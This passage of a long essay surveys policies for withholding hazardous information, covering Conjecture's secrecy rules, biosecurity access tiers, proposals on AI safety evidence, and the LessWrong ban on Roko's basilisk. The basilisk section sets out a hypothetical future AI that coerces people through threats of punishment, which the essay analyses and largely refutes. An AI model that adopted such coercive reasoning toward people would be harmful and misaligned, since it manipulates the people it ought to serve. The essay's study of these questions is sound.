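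Pace imagined the worst case for the CDC post. It might spread widely and destroy trust in the agency, so that people later observed a quarantine only half-heartedly and some died. He accepted that this would be severe, but not an existential catastrophe, and he reads Bostrom as making an exception to open discussion only for existential catastrophes. The post also had benefits for readers, who were deciding whether to go to the grocery store and needed to know when to rely on the CDC's advice and when to work things out for themselves. Institutions also change most easily during a crisis, so criticism ten years later would do less good. Pace compared the case to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose early criticism could have cost some life-saving charities their donations, but which in his view saved far more lives by directing money to better charities.

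A commenter replied that nobody had claimed the post would cause an existential catastrophe. The complaint was that it contained factual errors and encouraged people who knew nothing about the disease to ignore the CDC. If so, the dispute was about accuracy. Pace counts arguments with false conclusions as information hazards, but Bostrom's definition excludes them. An editor can deal with an error by correcting it.

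Pace thought of one kind of pandemic post he would remove, which was advice on how to escape a quarantine. He later added a note that this case was less clear than he had thought, because people often give such advice out of distrust of the government, which makes it partly political speech. He was not confident in any general rule.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, sets its boundary by subject. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The policy explicitly excludes facts that would merely damage the company's reputation, which is useful because any organisation with a secrecy procedure will be tempted to use it to avoid embarrassment. Within its subject, however, the policy restricts a lot. Any new project that could "conceivably" lead to such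 progress should start as a secret. Staff must also hide the company's interest in techniques that others have already published, because that interest might draw attention to them. In Bostrom's terms, Conjecture is guarding against an attention hazard as well as a data hazard.

Biologists have a more detailed test. The American government takes advice on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that others could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture or security, from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). After reviewing two papers on bird flu, the board published *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), which lists four attributes that may justify something other than ordinary publication:

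- The research produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has some comparable property, and could do substantial harm to mammals or other animals.
- The harm could come soon, not in the distant future.
- Countermeasures are missing, weak, scarce or otherwise vulnerable.
- Someone could misuse the research with little or no further information, and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

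A study need not have all four attributes. The board thinks one can be decisive, so if a strain is dangerous enough, it may matter less whether the harm is near or misuse is easy. The board also admits that reviewers have to judge for themselves what "near-term" and "substantial harm" mean. Two careful committees could therefore disagree about the same paper, as the board's own members did over one of the bird flu papers.

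The list covers what defenders can do and how skilled an attacker must be, both of which matter in the theory of withholding. But it omits how soon someone else would make the same discovery. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide on the EA Forum, includes this factor. Under the guide, readers first assess the information's potency, which depends on how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. They can share the information if its potency is low. If its potency is high, they should consider how many others already know the information or soon will. An institution that used only the board's attributes might keep restricting a finding that three other laboratories were about to publish.

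The board's report was only advisory. The US government issued guidance on dual-use research in 2024, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. An institution therefore has to check which guidance is in force before relying on it.

Newer proposals restrict biological data and software instead of papers. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered BDL-0 to BDL-4 and modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for pathogens. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, explains that a dataset's level depends on how much it could help AI models acquire dangerous abilities. Each level keeps the controls of the level below and adds more. Most biological data would stay open. The controls would apply only to new data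 on viruses, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it escapes immunity.

It is less clear how much support the five levels have. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the paper's abstract, they endorsed an appeal about preventing misuse of such AI. Someone could sign that appeal without agreeing to any particular set of levels.

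*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers models trained on such data. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. The lowest includes tools that predict whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes models trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on what different variants do. Under the framework, developers should raise a tool's level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

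These factors can conflict. Carter and Butchello put a very general model of proteins or genomes at the second-lowest level if nobody has validated it in a laboratory. They put another model one level higher because it designs variants that escape existing immunity, even though it works only on one harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A developer who only counted risk factors might have ranked the two models the other way round.

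In AI research, two proposals from 2026 start from a different worry, that companies may use danger as an excuse for not showing their evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, let authors withhold material if publishing it would materially raise the risk of misuse or a security, privacy or legal risk. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks for a written case instead of a general test. Anyone who wants to restrict something would have to describe who could misuse it, how and on what scale, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be.

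### How many levels there are

The table compares the policies that set out a procedure.

| Policy | Levels | Who decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong member's proposal | Open, behind a test, never posted | Poster, small circle or moderator | No set procedure |
| Conjecture | Public, private, secret | Staff ask, coordinator may object | Whole team agrees, with the coordinator or outside advisers |
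| NSABB | No fixed levels; changes to content, timing or distribution | The research institution | New countermeasures can change the decision |
| Carter and Butchello | Four risk levels, two kinds of access | Developer or hosting platform | Developers revise risk levels as knowledge improves |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Public, controlled, restricted | Authors propose, reviewers check | A confidential panel can require a more open tier |
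| Navaie | Public, redacted, controlled, delayed | Named committee | Review date or condition; appeal to a partly new committee |

Conjecture's staff may share secret information only with people on a written list, and private information only with groups named in the project's document. The company tells staff to use the private level sparingly because it can be unclear who belongs to a group. It keeps the level because staff don't have time to record every conversation with a collaborator.

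Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), a version published for other organisations, explains why the company compartmentalises so much. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. Conjecture therefore keeps secrets within project teams. It also restricts whole projects instead of single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. Harmless ideas inside a secret project therefore become secret too, unless everyone who knows the secret agrees in writing to exempt them.

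Carter and Butchello's levels differ in that they depend on what the user receives as well as on the tool. A user who receives the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. A developer who instead keeps the model on a server and lets users send it requests can watch for odd ones and refuse them. Server users therefore face the same checks as people who receive a full copy of a tool one level lower.

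At the third level, for example, a user who wants a full copy must prove their identity, show some link to the scientific community and give a reason. A user who only sends requests needs little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the highest level, a user who wants a full copy must have a specific project, and the developer may ask for grant documents or call a colleague who knows of the plans. Carter and Butchello argue that running tools on a server can also widen access, because many small laboratories lack the computers and expertise to run a full copy.

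Navaie's four levels are closer to a list of methods than a scale of danger. Redaction changes the content, controlled access changes the distribution and delayed release changes the timing. None of them is permanent secrecy. Even at the last level, researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why, and they release it when the risk has fallen or a defence exists. If neither ever happens, the delay never ends, and the policy works much like the "never post" rule on LessWrong, even though it is still called a delay.

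Vishwarupe and colleagues limit what authors may claim when they withhold evidence from the public. Authors who show their evidence to a confidential panel may still make a strong but qualified claim. Those who refuse even that may mention their result as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This discourages needless secrecy, since authors who restrict too much weaken their own papers. The rule suits safety claims, because the public needs a reason to believe them. It would do little to stop a company from hiding a discovery that it never wanted to publish.

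The LessWrong proposal has an unusual middle level. A reader who wanted to see a protected idea would first answer questions, or talk to someone who already knew it, to find out whether they held the beliefs that made it harmful. Anyone likely to regret reading it would be warned. Those who insisted would get a second, clearer warning and then the key, or would have to explain to a moderator why they wanted to take the risk. The proposer recognized that the questions must not give the idea away. This may be difficult, because a good question about someone's beliefs will hint at the argument that depends on them.

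### Who decides

The choice of decision-maker matters most when people disagree, and policies often settle disagreements through a default. At Conjecture, anyone can ask for a project to start as a secret, and the answer is normally yes. The coordinator, who is the company's chief executive, has to justify a refusal. In Navaie's procedure, the people who want secrecy must justify it. They have to complete all five parts of a template:

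- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which disclosure level they have chosen
- the date or condition for looking at the decision again

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction.

Conjecture's default towards secrecy fits its worry that a leak could be catastrophic and that nobody can tell beforehand which leaks will be. Navaie's default towards openness fits a worry about researchers who use information hazards as an excuse to hide inconvenient evidence. Neither default is right for every organisation, but a default towards secrecy has a greater need for outside checks, because the people who could object may never learn that anything was withheld.

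Conjecture gives a lot of power to one coordinator, who knows every secret, can veto new members of a secret project, and judges whether a leak was deliberate. Anyone who leaks deliberately is dismissed immediately. The policy applies to senior managers too, and if the chief executive is the suspect, the next person in line judges the case. The company has also considered bringing in outsiders for such decisions. A single coordinator can at least see when two secret teams are duplicating work, which would be difficult if each team kept its own secrets.

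Navaie's committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the field. The lead researcher knows the material best but also has the most to gain from the decision, whether by publishing an impressive result or by hiding a weak one. As a safeguard, Navaie requires the publication to name the members, who must also sign the decision. For claims that a company will use to justify deploying a system, Navaie requires a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve research on human subjects. Nobody has tested whether such committees reach better decisions. Navaie did check part of the wider proposal, a scoring system for papers, and raters agreed well on eight papers, but that is little evidence of how a committee would handle a dangerous result.

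NSABB leaves the decision to research institutions, guided by national and international discussion. This keeps the decision close to people who understand the experiment, but it also means that many institutions decide separately, and the unilateralist's curse can arise under those conditions. A shared list of attributes helps only if institutions interpret it the same way.

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the developer of a tool or a platform that hosts many tools usually decides. Few academic developers know how biological weapons are made, which is part of what they need to know to judge the risk properly. Checking users takes staff time that a university group may not have once its grant ends. The checks can also be unfair, because an email address from an established university looks more legitimate than one from a new organisation in a poor country. For this reason, several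 experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than a program to make the judgement.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* also objects that academic incentives discourage restricted release. Its author sits on academic promotion and tenure committees, and writes that they reward open publication, open code and freely available models. It took years to persuade them to give credit for open software, and most would not see a carefully restricted release as a comparable achievement. The researcher would also have to pay to keep the service running. This seems a serious problem because, according to the same post, academic laboratories build most of the latest biological models. A funder could partly solve it by paying for the hosting, as Carter and Butchello recommend, but that would not change what promotion committees value.

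Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals, and many funders, require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several of their interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. An author who wants to withhold something usually has to ask for an exception. For one study, *Science* accepted a tiered arrangement that the biosecurity organisation IBBIS helped to design.

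On a forum, the moderators decide, and their main choice is how much discretion to admit to. LessWrong's later rules let them remove material that seriously threatens the site's long-term values, mission and culture, though only "to a very limited degree". When a member asked what this meant, the team replied that it preferred not to promise never to delete anything, because it could imagine cases where it would regret that promise. The member had already suggested a reason to stay vague, since an exact list of offences helps troublemakers find harmful things that are not on it. But vague rules also silence cautious people, as Huemer warns.

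Pace describes how he would use this discretion if someone posted a design for a deadly pathogen. He would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about the subject. If the author seemed indifferent to the danger, Pace would keep the post off the site. He could not stop the author from publishing it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search engines, so removing the post would make the design harder to find.

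### How a restriction ends, and whether outsiders know of it

Restrictions tend to outlast their reasons unless someone is responsible for reviewing them. Navaie gives every restriction a review date or a condition for review. The committee publishes a log entry listing the disclosure level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can then challenge the restriction for being too broad, the committee for being too close to the study, or a delay for running past its review date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

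Outsiders who appeal are still at a disadvantage because they have not seen the material. They can point out that a review date has passed or that a committee member works for the company, but they would struggle to show that the danger isn't real.

Conjecture reviews its policy and its lists of who knows what every quarter, but it sets no review date for individual secrets. A secret project can become private only if everyone on it and the coordinator agree. A private project can become public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still approaching candidates for the outside group, and it gave Yudkowsky and three other AI safety researchers as examples. The company advises against trying to make public information private again, and treats anything it has shared publicly as permanently public.

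The two policies also differ on whether outsiders should know that a secret exists. Conjecture would ideally reveal how many secret projects it has only to people who need to know. But it also asks staff to practise what it calls meta-honesty. They should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of withholding some information, and explain why. A member of a secret project may admit to working on one and say nothing more. This partly protects the norm of truthful reporting, since nobody has to lie, but it does not help people who never think to ask.

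Navaie's log gives outsiders much more information, but it could create an attention hazard. An entry recording that a laboratory has withheld a particular kind of material shows an attacker where to look, much as the missing sentences in the Smyth report did. The risk should be smaller if laboratories record every restriction, including the dull ones, because a single entry then stands out less. Navaie thinks a log can record a restriction's existence and basic rationale without defeating its purpose. That is plausible for a set of test questions, but less plausible when the category itself is the dangerous idea.

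Members of LessWrong ran into the same difficulty. The discussion that produced the tiered proposal had opened with one member's draft of a public notice. The draft said that the moderators had banned one specific topic and that readers need not worry about coming up with it themselves. Another member objected that new readers would go looking for the topic, and a newcomer replied that they had done so. The member who drafted the notice had asked for a policy "no more and no less vague than needed for safety", but there may be no wording that is both vague enough to keep people from searching and clear enough to tell them what not to post.

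Even when a forum won't reverse a deletion, it can reduce what the author loses. After Yudkowsky published the deletion policy, a reader suggested sending people their deleted posts, arguing that destroying someone's work is rude even if the post was rude too. The LessWrong team later explained that authors always keep access to what it removes, and that in most cases it could instead make a post "unlisted", so that people with a link could keep discussing it but others would not come across it.

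During an outbreak, researchers all over the world want data on how the new virus spreads and escapes immunity, which are the data that the Biosecurity Data Levels would control most tightly. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. A committee that meets once a month would be too slow to lift these restrictions, so the levels would need an emergency exception that somebody could use within days. Such an exception would also be dangerous, because nobody could withdraw the data when the outbreak ended.

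### One discovery under three policies

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of policy can matter. A team of five at an AI company, studying why a language model gives misleading answers, develops a way to detect them and accidentally finds an adjustment that makes training any model 20% cheaper. Everyone would like to publish the detector. The adjustment might help careless companies build more powerful systems sooner, but it would also save universities money.

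Conjecture's policy clearly covers the adjustment, because it lists techniques for training models faster as an example of information hazards. The project becomes secret as soon as one person asks. The team writes down who knows and talks about the work in person where possible. All five members and the coordinator must agree before the project can move even to the private level. If each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six do is 53%, so a release that nearly everyone favours may fail about half the time. The detector stays secret along with the adjustment unless the team agrees in writing to exempt it.

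Navaie's procedure makes publication the default. The detector supports a claim about safety, so outsiders should be able to test it. If the team wants to withhold the adjustment, the committee must describe who would misuse it and how much harm would follow. "Some company might make faster progress" may be too vague, and the committee would then have no approved ground for withholding it. If the committee accepts the argument, it can publish the detector, redact the adjustment and set a review for the following year. Little is lost by the redaction because the detector works without the adjustment. A university that wants cheaper training can see from the log that something was withheld, and can appeal.

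Under the LessWrong member's proposal, the team would first consult a small circle, because it would be unsure whether writing down the adjustment was itself dangerous. The circle has no template to complete and no deadline. The test and warnings would be useless, because the adjustment doesn't harm its readers and a careless company would accept any warning. The circle can therefore only tell the team whether to post it.

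If a rival company published the same adjustment three months later, secrecy would protect almost nothing, but none of the three policies would end it automatically. Conjecture's team would still need its six agreements, and might not get them, because the company also hides its interest in techniques that others have published. The LessWrong circle would have to decide to meet again. Navaie's committee could have prepared by naming independent rediscovery as a trigger for review when it filled in the template.

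## Bans and closed discussion in online communities

In 2010, LessWrong banned discussion of a thought experiment now called Roko's basilisk, after the user who posted it and a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The case is unusually well documented because the people involved kept arguing about it in public for years.

### What Roko argued

Roko posted the argument in July 2010. It builds on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but someone who defects against a cooperator gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of rational choice under which two agents can cooperate in this situation if they understand each other's reasoning well enough, even if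 a long time separates them and neither can affect the other.

According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko noticed that the same reasoning seems to allow threats. A very powerful future AI that wanted what is good for humanity would want people to build it as soon as possible. It might commit itself to punishing anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would then have a reason to give. The AI would gain nothing by threatening people who had never thought of it, since they could not respond, so the argument seemed to endanger only those who had heard it.

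Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky hoped for, one that would act on what humanity would want after further reflection. Many later accounts reverse his conclusion and describe the argument as an appeal for donations.

### Why the argument probably fails

Most LessWrong users who commented on the argument rejected it. The usual objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people for their past choices uses up resources and cannot change those choices. Yudkowsky also raised this objection in a 2014 Reddit comment, but he warned that it is weaker than it looks. If a decision theory lets agents keep promises to one another at a loss to themselves, it may also let them carry out threats at a loss.

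Yudkowsky put more weight on another problem. The AI would benefit from people's fear and not from punishing them, so its best plan would be to let them believe the threat and then not carry it out. To be confident that it would punish them, they would need very detailed knowledge of how it reasons. Two AIs that could inspect each other's programs might have such knowledge, but he thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, had it.

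People can also refuse to give in to threats as a general policy, which removes the reason for making them. Yudkowsky illustrated this in a different context with two people dividing $10, where a fair share is $5 and one person demands $6 or else both get nothing. If the other person agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, the person making the demand gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the demand isn't worth making. Nobody has proved that theories like Yudkowsky's always resist blackmail, so the refutation of Roko's argument is informal. But the threat works only if all of these objections fail.

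### The deletion and the threats that followed

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post soon after it appeared. He called Roko an idiot, wrote partly in capital letters, and told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares, as Roko said it had already done to someone at Yudkowsky's research institute, and because it might make future AIs more likely to carry out such threats. He then deleted the post and all the comments under it, and banned the topic. He did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account shortly afterwards.

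The ban partly worked at first. When other members asked what the post had contained, people who had read it declined to say. But copies survived, and one member announced that he had a backup of everything the moderators had removed from Roko's post and the rest of the site.

In December 2010 Yudkowsky deleted more material, apparently from *Best career models for doing research?* (2010), a thread about academic careers. Seven weeks earlier, a user called waitingforgodel had vowed to answer any such deletion by raising the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.0001%. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), waitingforgodel announced that this had now happened, 20 minutes after the deletion. The method was to email or phone American conservatives about a law that they would probably support, and that waitingforgodel believed would make a dangerous AI more likely to arrive before a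 safe one. The user was also building a website to display posts as they were deleted.

Readers were appalled, and the announcement ended up with a score of −75. One calculated that 0.0001% of the world's population was about 6,790 people and considered that harm out of proportion to a blog comment. Another thought a few emails would change the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ at most, a billionth of the amount threatened. Waitingforgodel had chosen the 0.0001% figure to match what the user believed was Yudkowsky's estimate of how much the original deletion had reduced the risk, but admitted after checking saved copies of the discussion that Yudkowsky had never given one.

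Yudkowsky ignored the threat. That was probably wise, since giving in would have shown other users that threats work. But by then the ban had turned a disagreement about an obscure argument into a fight over who controlled the forum, which people with no interest in decision theory could join.

### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the forum's members believed the argument. Members could not correct this on LessWrong because the topic was still banned there, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. A commenter in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) explains that RationalWiki also ranked highly in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found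 the story and repeated it. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

By 2015 the ban was no longer in force. LessWrong published a full explanation of the argument and invited members to send curious people there, though moderators could still delete poor discussions of it. The commenter from 2022 says somebody still asks about the basilisk about once a year.

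People who took part describe several ways the ban made things worse. One is that an unexplained ban looks like confirmation of the danger. A reader who replied to waitingforgodel had seen Roko's post when it first appeared and had not taken it seriously. The reader became distressed only after learning that Yudkowsky had censored the post and concluding that others must have seen something in it. The same reader blamed much of the distress on existing anxiety, depression and isolation. Outsiders made a similar inference about the whole forum. Alignment Forum points out that writers who claimed LessWrong's users feared the basilisk had no evidence for it except the moderation.

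Yudkowsky deleted the objections along with the argument. Anyone who later found the argument elsewhere was likely to see it without the replies. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one user complains that the forum's position was buried in comments with long chains of references, while its critics had a well-formatted article. Another thinks Yudkowsky should have used Roko's post to teach people why such arguments fail. Losing the replies matters more here than it would for a pathogen design, because a good counterargument is most of the protection against a frightening argument.

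Members discussing a public notice about the ban found that secrecy also made people curious. But one user who asked what the idea was received several warnings and decided to leave it alone. Another was pleased with the ban, never wanted to learn what the topic was, and resented waitingforgodel for making it harder to avoid. The ban helped these readers avoid the topic, and would have helped them more if everyone else had stopped discussing it.

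### Yudkowsky's reasons and the critics' case

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never believed Roko's version of the argument, but he feared that some variant of it might work. He was also shocked that Roko had posted the idea on the public internet while believing it would get its readers tortured. Since the idea offered readers no benefit, Yudkowsky considered even a tiny chance of harm enough reason to delete it.

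He also thought that experts should not explain publicly why a hazard fails, because someone might see how to repair it. This helps explain why he deleted the objections. He had noticed the same class of ideas in 2004 or 2005 and assumed that anyone clever enough to think of one would also know to keep quiet. Roko's independent rediscovery about five years later showed him he was wrong.

His statements about the readers he wanted to protect are not entirely consistent. In December 2010 he wrote that he had deleted the post "strictly to protect readers", and that the idea had severely distressed people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or similar tendencies in at least two cases he knew of. He added that he had not known about this kind of immediate harm when he deleted the post, but the first reason he gave in July was nightmares.

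One member defended the ban by arguing that if the banned argument is false, it doesn't deserve protection, and if it is true, no informed person would want to read it. Others replied that people learn a lot from understanding why a false argument fails, and that the ban also covered conversations in which they might have learnt this. One asked whether the forum should also delete discussions of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case hell exists, because somebody might find it convincing. Another critic worried that the ban set a precedent for moderators to delete almost anything by citing the danger of an AI disaster, since nobody can measure how a blog post changes the chance of one, or even say whether the chance goes up or down.

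The most serious problem with Yudkowsky's reasoning is that it compares reading the idea with not reading it. A moderator has to choose between leaving a post up and deleting it in front of an audience. Write q for the chance that the idea is harmful and h for the harm it would then do to each reader. The expected harm is

q × h × (number of readers)

and only the number of readers depends on what the moderator does. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the plausibility of the argument didn't matter, but this doesn't favour deletion. If 2,000 people would have read the post and the deletion brought it two million readers instead, the expected harm rose a thousandfold, however small q was. He could hardly have predicted this, and he later wrote that he would have kept quiet if he had.

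### What one case cannot show

Nobody knows how many people would have heard of the basilisk if Yudkowsky had left the post alone. The idea combined a superintelligent AI, torture and a threat to anyone who read about it, and might have spread anyway. Yudkowsky insulted the post's author, deleted the discussion, gave little public explanation and kept the ban for years, and any of these could have been the main reason it spread. A quiet deletion with a polite private message might have ended the matter in a day.

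The case is also famous because the suppression failed. If 100 forums each delete a frightening post and one deletion becomes a scandal, outsiders hear only about that one and conclude that deletion backfires. A LessWrong commenter made this point and cited a large technology forum on Reddit, where a program silently removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that silent removal could fool active users for long, since they would wonder why nobody replied to them. The Alignment Forum also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a case this isolated and unusual.

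It is also unclear how much harm the extra readers suffered. If the argument fails, most of them lost only a few minutes. The clearest harms were the distress of some anxious readers and the damage to LessWrong's reputation.

### Closed circles in biosecurity and AI safety

A group can avoid public scandals by keeping hazardous subjects inside a trusted circle, but this puts outsiders and newcomers at a disadvantage. According to one account from biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, newcomers can't learn what they are allowed to discuss. Senior people disagree about which ideas are too dangerous, and they hesitate to explain their reasons because the explanation may itself be dangerous. Much of the community-building depends on staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, who are particularly cautious and have little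 time to teach their judgement to newcomers one at a time.

Newcomers respond by deferring. A researcher quoted in the account says many junior people concentrate on a few ideas that everyone regards as safe to think about, mainly protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects air. As a result, other defences that would be harmless to study may get too little attention. A professor sympathetic to the movement could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

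Secrecy also weakens advocates' case to governments. High-end respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost around $8 billion a year, not including storage. An official would reasonably ask which pandemic could justify that, and advocates may feel unable to share the answer. One adviser thought that unexplained policy requests had already made outsiders suspicious.

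Hazards are only one reason for this silence. A grantmaker who replied to the account admitted that their own organisation could publish much more, but often didn't because it lacked time or worried about public relations or the feelings of possible donors. These obstacles seem easier to remove, and removing them would give newcomers more to learn from without releasing anything dangerous.

The testimony about AI safety groups is more mixed. A LessWrong commenter reports that a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, described extreme secrecy there. The commenter says that pressure to keep secrets the researcher considered fairly trivial contributed to a severe mental health crisis. This account is second-hand, and such a crisis can have many causes. But secrecy may plausibly make distress worse, because people can't easily talk to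 friends about a worry they have promised not to mention.

In 2010, someone who had studied cults raised a related concern that small groups with confidential knowledge and a grand mission can lose touch with outside opinion, so that members judge what is normal only by one another. A visitor who had spent two weekends at the institute's house for research fellows replied that people there disagreed openly, often criticised Yudkowsky, and had read his essays on how groups become cults. Both may be right, since a group can be aware of this danger and still be exposed to it.

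Self-censorship can have similar effects without any formal circle. *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) describes LessWrong users who avoid saying anything that might speed up AI progress. They drop a line of thought when it comes too close to the subject, and some won't mention a published paper in case they draw attention to it. This makes it harder to reason together, including about subjects that only touch on AI progress. DaemonicSigil would still withhold the design of a very powerful AI, but thinks people should treat the silence as a serious handicap and work harder to reduce it.

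### Forums for people who use drugs

Moderators of forums for people who use drugs often have to weigh the benefits of safety information against the risk of misuse. For *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven moderators from three such forums on Reddit, which ranged in size from 220,000 to over a million members. Three moderated a general drugs forum, three a forum about new synthetic drugs, and one a forum about MDMA. The researchers had invited all 14 active moderators, of whom 11 agreed and seven finished. They also studied the general forum's removal records and the rules of its automatic filter.

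The forums aim to make drug use less dangerous, without condemning it. One moderator used to remove every post by someone who was combining opioids with alcohol or sedatives, but now sometimes leaves such posts up, because a dozen replies calling it a bad idea may persuade the poster better than a single removal notice. Those replies may also teach other readers. Moderators do remove replies that recommend a potentially lethal dose to beginners, because the advice could kill someone before anyone corrects it. In both cases they consider what readers will learn from the whole discussion.

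Moderators have much less freedom over posts about where to buy drugs. Reddit forbids these posts and has closed forums that allowed them, so moderators hand out long or permanent bans. One moderator thinks the rule also makes users less safe, because before Reddit began enforcing it in 2017, users could review sellers and warn one another about contaminated batches. Reddit does allow people to discuss where to buy safety equipment, such as scales and testing kits.

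The automatic filter handles these distinctions badly. One moderator wants it to remove a question about where to find heroin on holiday but keep a report from someone who took heroin on holiday, and it often fails to distinguish the two. People looking for a dealer can avoid the filter by typing a filtered word with spaces between the letters. The filter also contains rules that are no longer needed. One forum's filter still checks for a spelling mistake that was typical of a spam campaign that has ended. No moderator can remember all the rules, and those who inherited them don't always know what they were for.

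Unlike LessWrong in 2010, these moderators usually explain themselves. They message the author with the reason for a removal, and automated replies direct people to reliable safety information or a more suitable forum. One moderator reported "little to no negative opinion" of their practices. That fits the idea that explanation prevents resentment, but it is only a moderator's impression. Wang and colleagues did not interview the people whose posts were removed, or measure whether any of these decisions prevented an overdose. Explanation is also easier for these moderators, because they can say that a dose is lethal without increasing the danger.

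### The case for vetting in private

Even if most of these complaints are valid, defenders of closed circles can point out that withholding information is easier to undo than publishing it, so it makes sense to consult a few knowledgeable people first. Roko, for example, thought the argument in his post might harm its readers. A private conversation would have let him hear objections without exposing anyone else, and the delay would have done almost no harm.

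DaemonicSigil adds that research can be useful even if it never leaves the circle. A person can write a program, run it and tell a few trusted colleagues what happened, and all of them will understand the problem better. DaemonicSigil suggests that such groups publish an email address so they don't miss outsiders' ideas, and ask for a working demonstration to discourage cranks. Outsiders would learn nothing in return, so this wouldn't help the biosecurity newcomers. They would gain more from a private forum with clear admission rules, a written manual or a person they could ask, all proposed in the biosecurity account.

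DaemonicSigil would also let authors show a post only to logged-in users, or only to those with a minimum score from other members' votes. Anyone can open an account, so the login rule would stop search engines and casual visitors but not a determined attacker. A minimum score would be harder to get around, but it measures popularity rather than trustworthiness.

Closed circles also leak. One LessWrong member observed that some religions reveal their deepest teachings only after years of initiation and oaths, yet anyone can now find many of those teachings online within minutes. Another replied that the recipe for Coca-Cola has proved much harder to find, and that a secret lasts if the people who know it have good reasons to keep it. A circle that only vets ideas before publication may need to keep each one secret for just a few weeks, which is easier than hiding a hazard for decades despite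 resignations and quarrels among members.

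## Scientific papers that were withheld, redacted or shared by tiers

Before a paper appears, usually only its authors, some of their colleagues, a few reviewers and an editor have read it. A journal therefore has a better chance of keeping a secret than a forum, where hundreds of people may read a post before a moderator does. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of print in 1939. Biologists have tried to keep findings secret at least three times since 2011, in work on bird flu, a botulinum toxin, and toxins that AI tools had redesigned.

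### Fission research, 1939–1942

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The idea remained speculation until December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms could split. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction was possible. In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He suggested that physicists might keep such results out of the journals because they could lead to bombs.

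Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University in New York, disagreed at first. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a chain reaction and called that remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if one may die of it. Fermi gave way, and he and Szilard sent their results to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. This gave them a dated record of the discovery without making it public.

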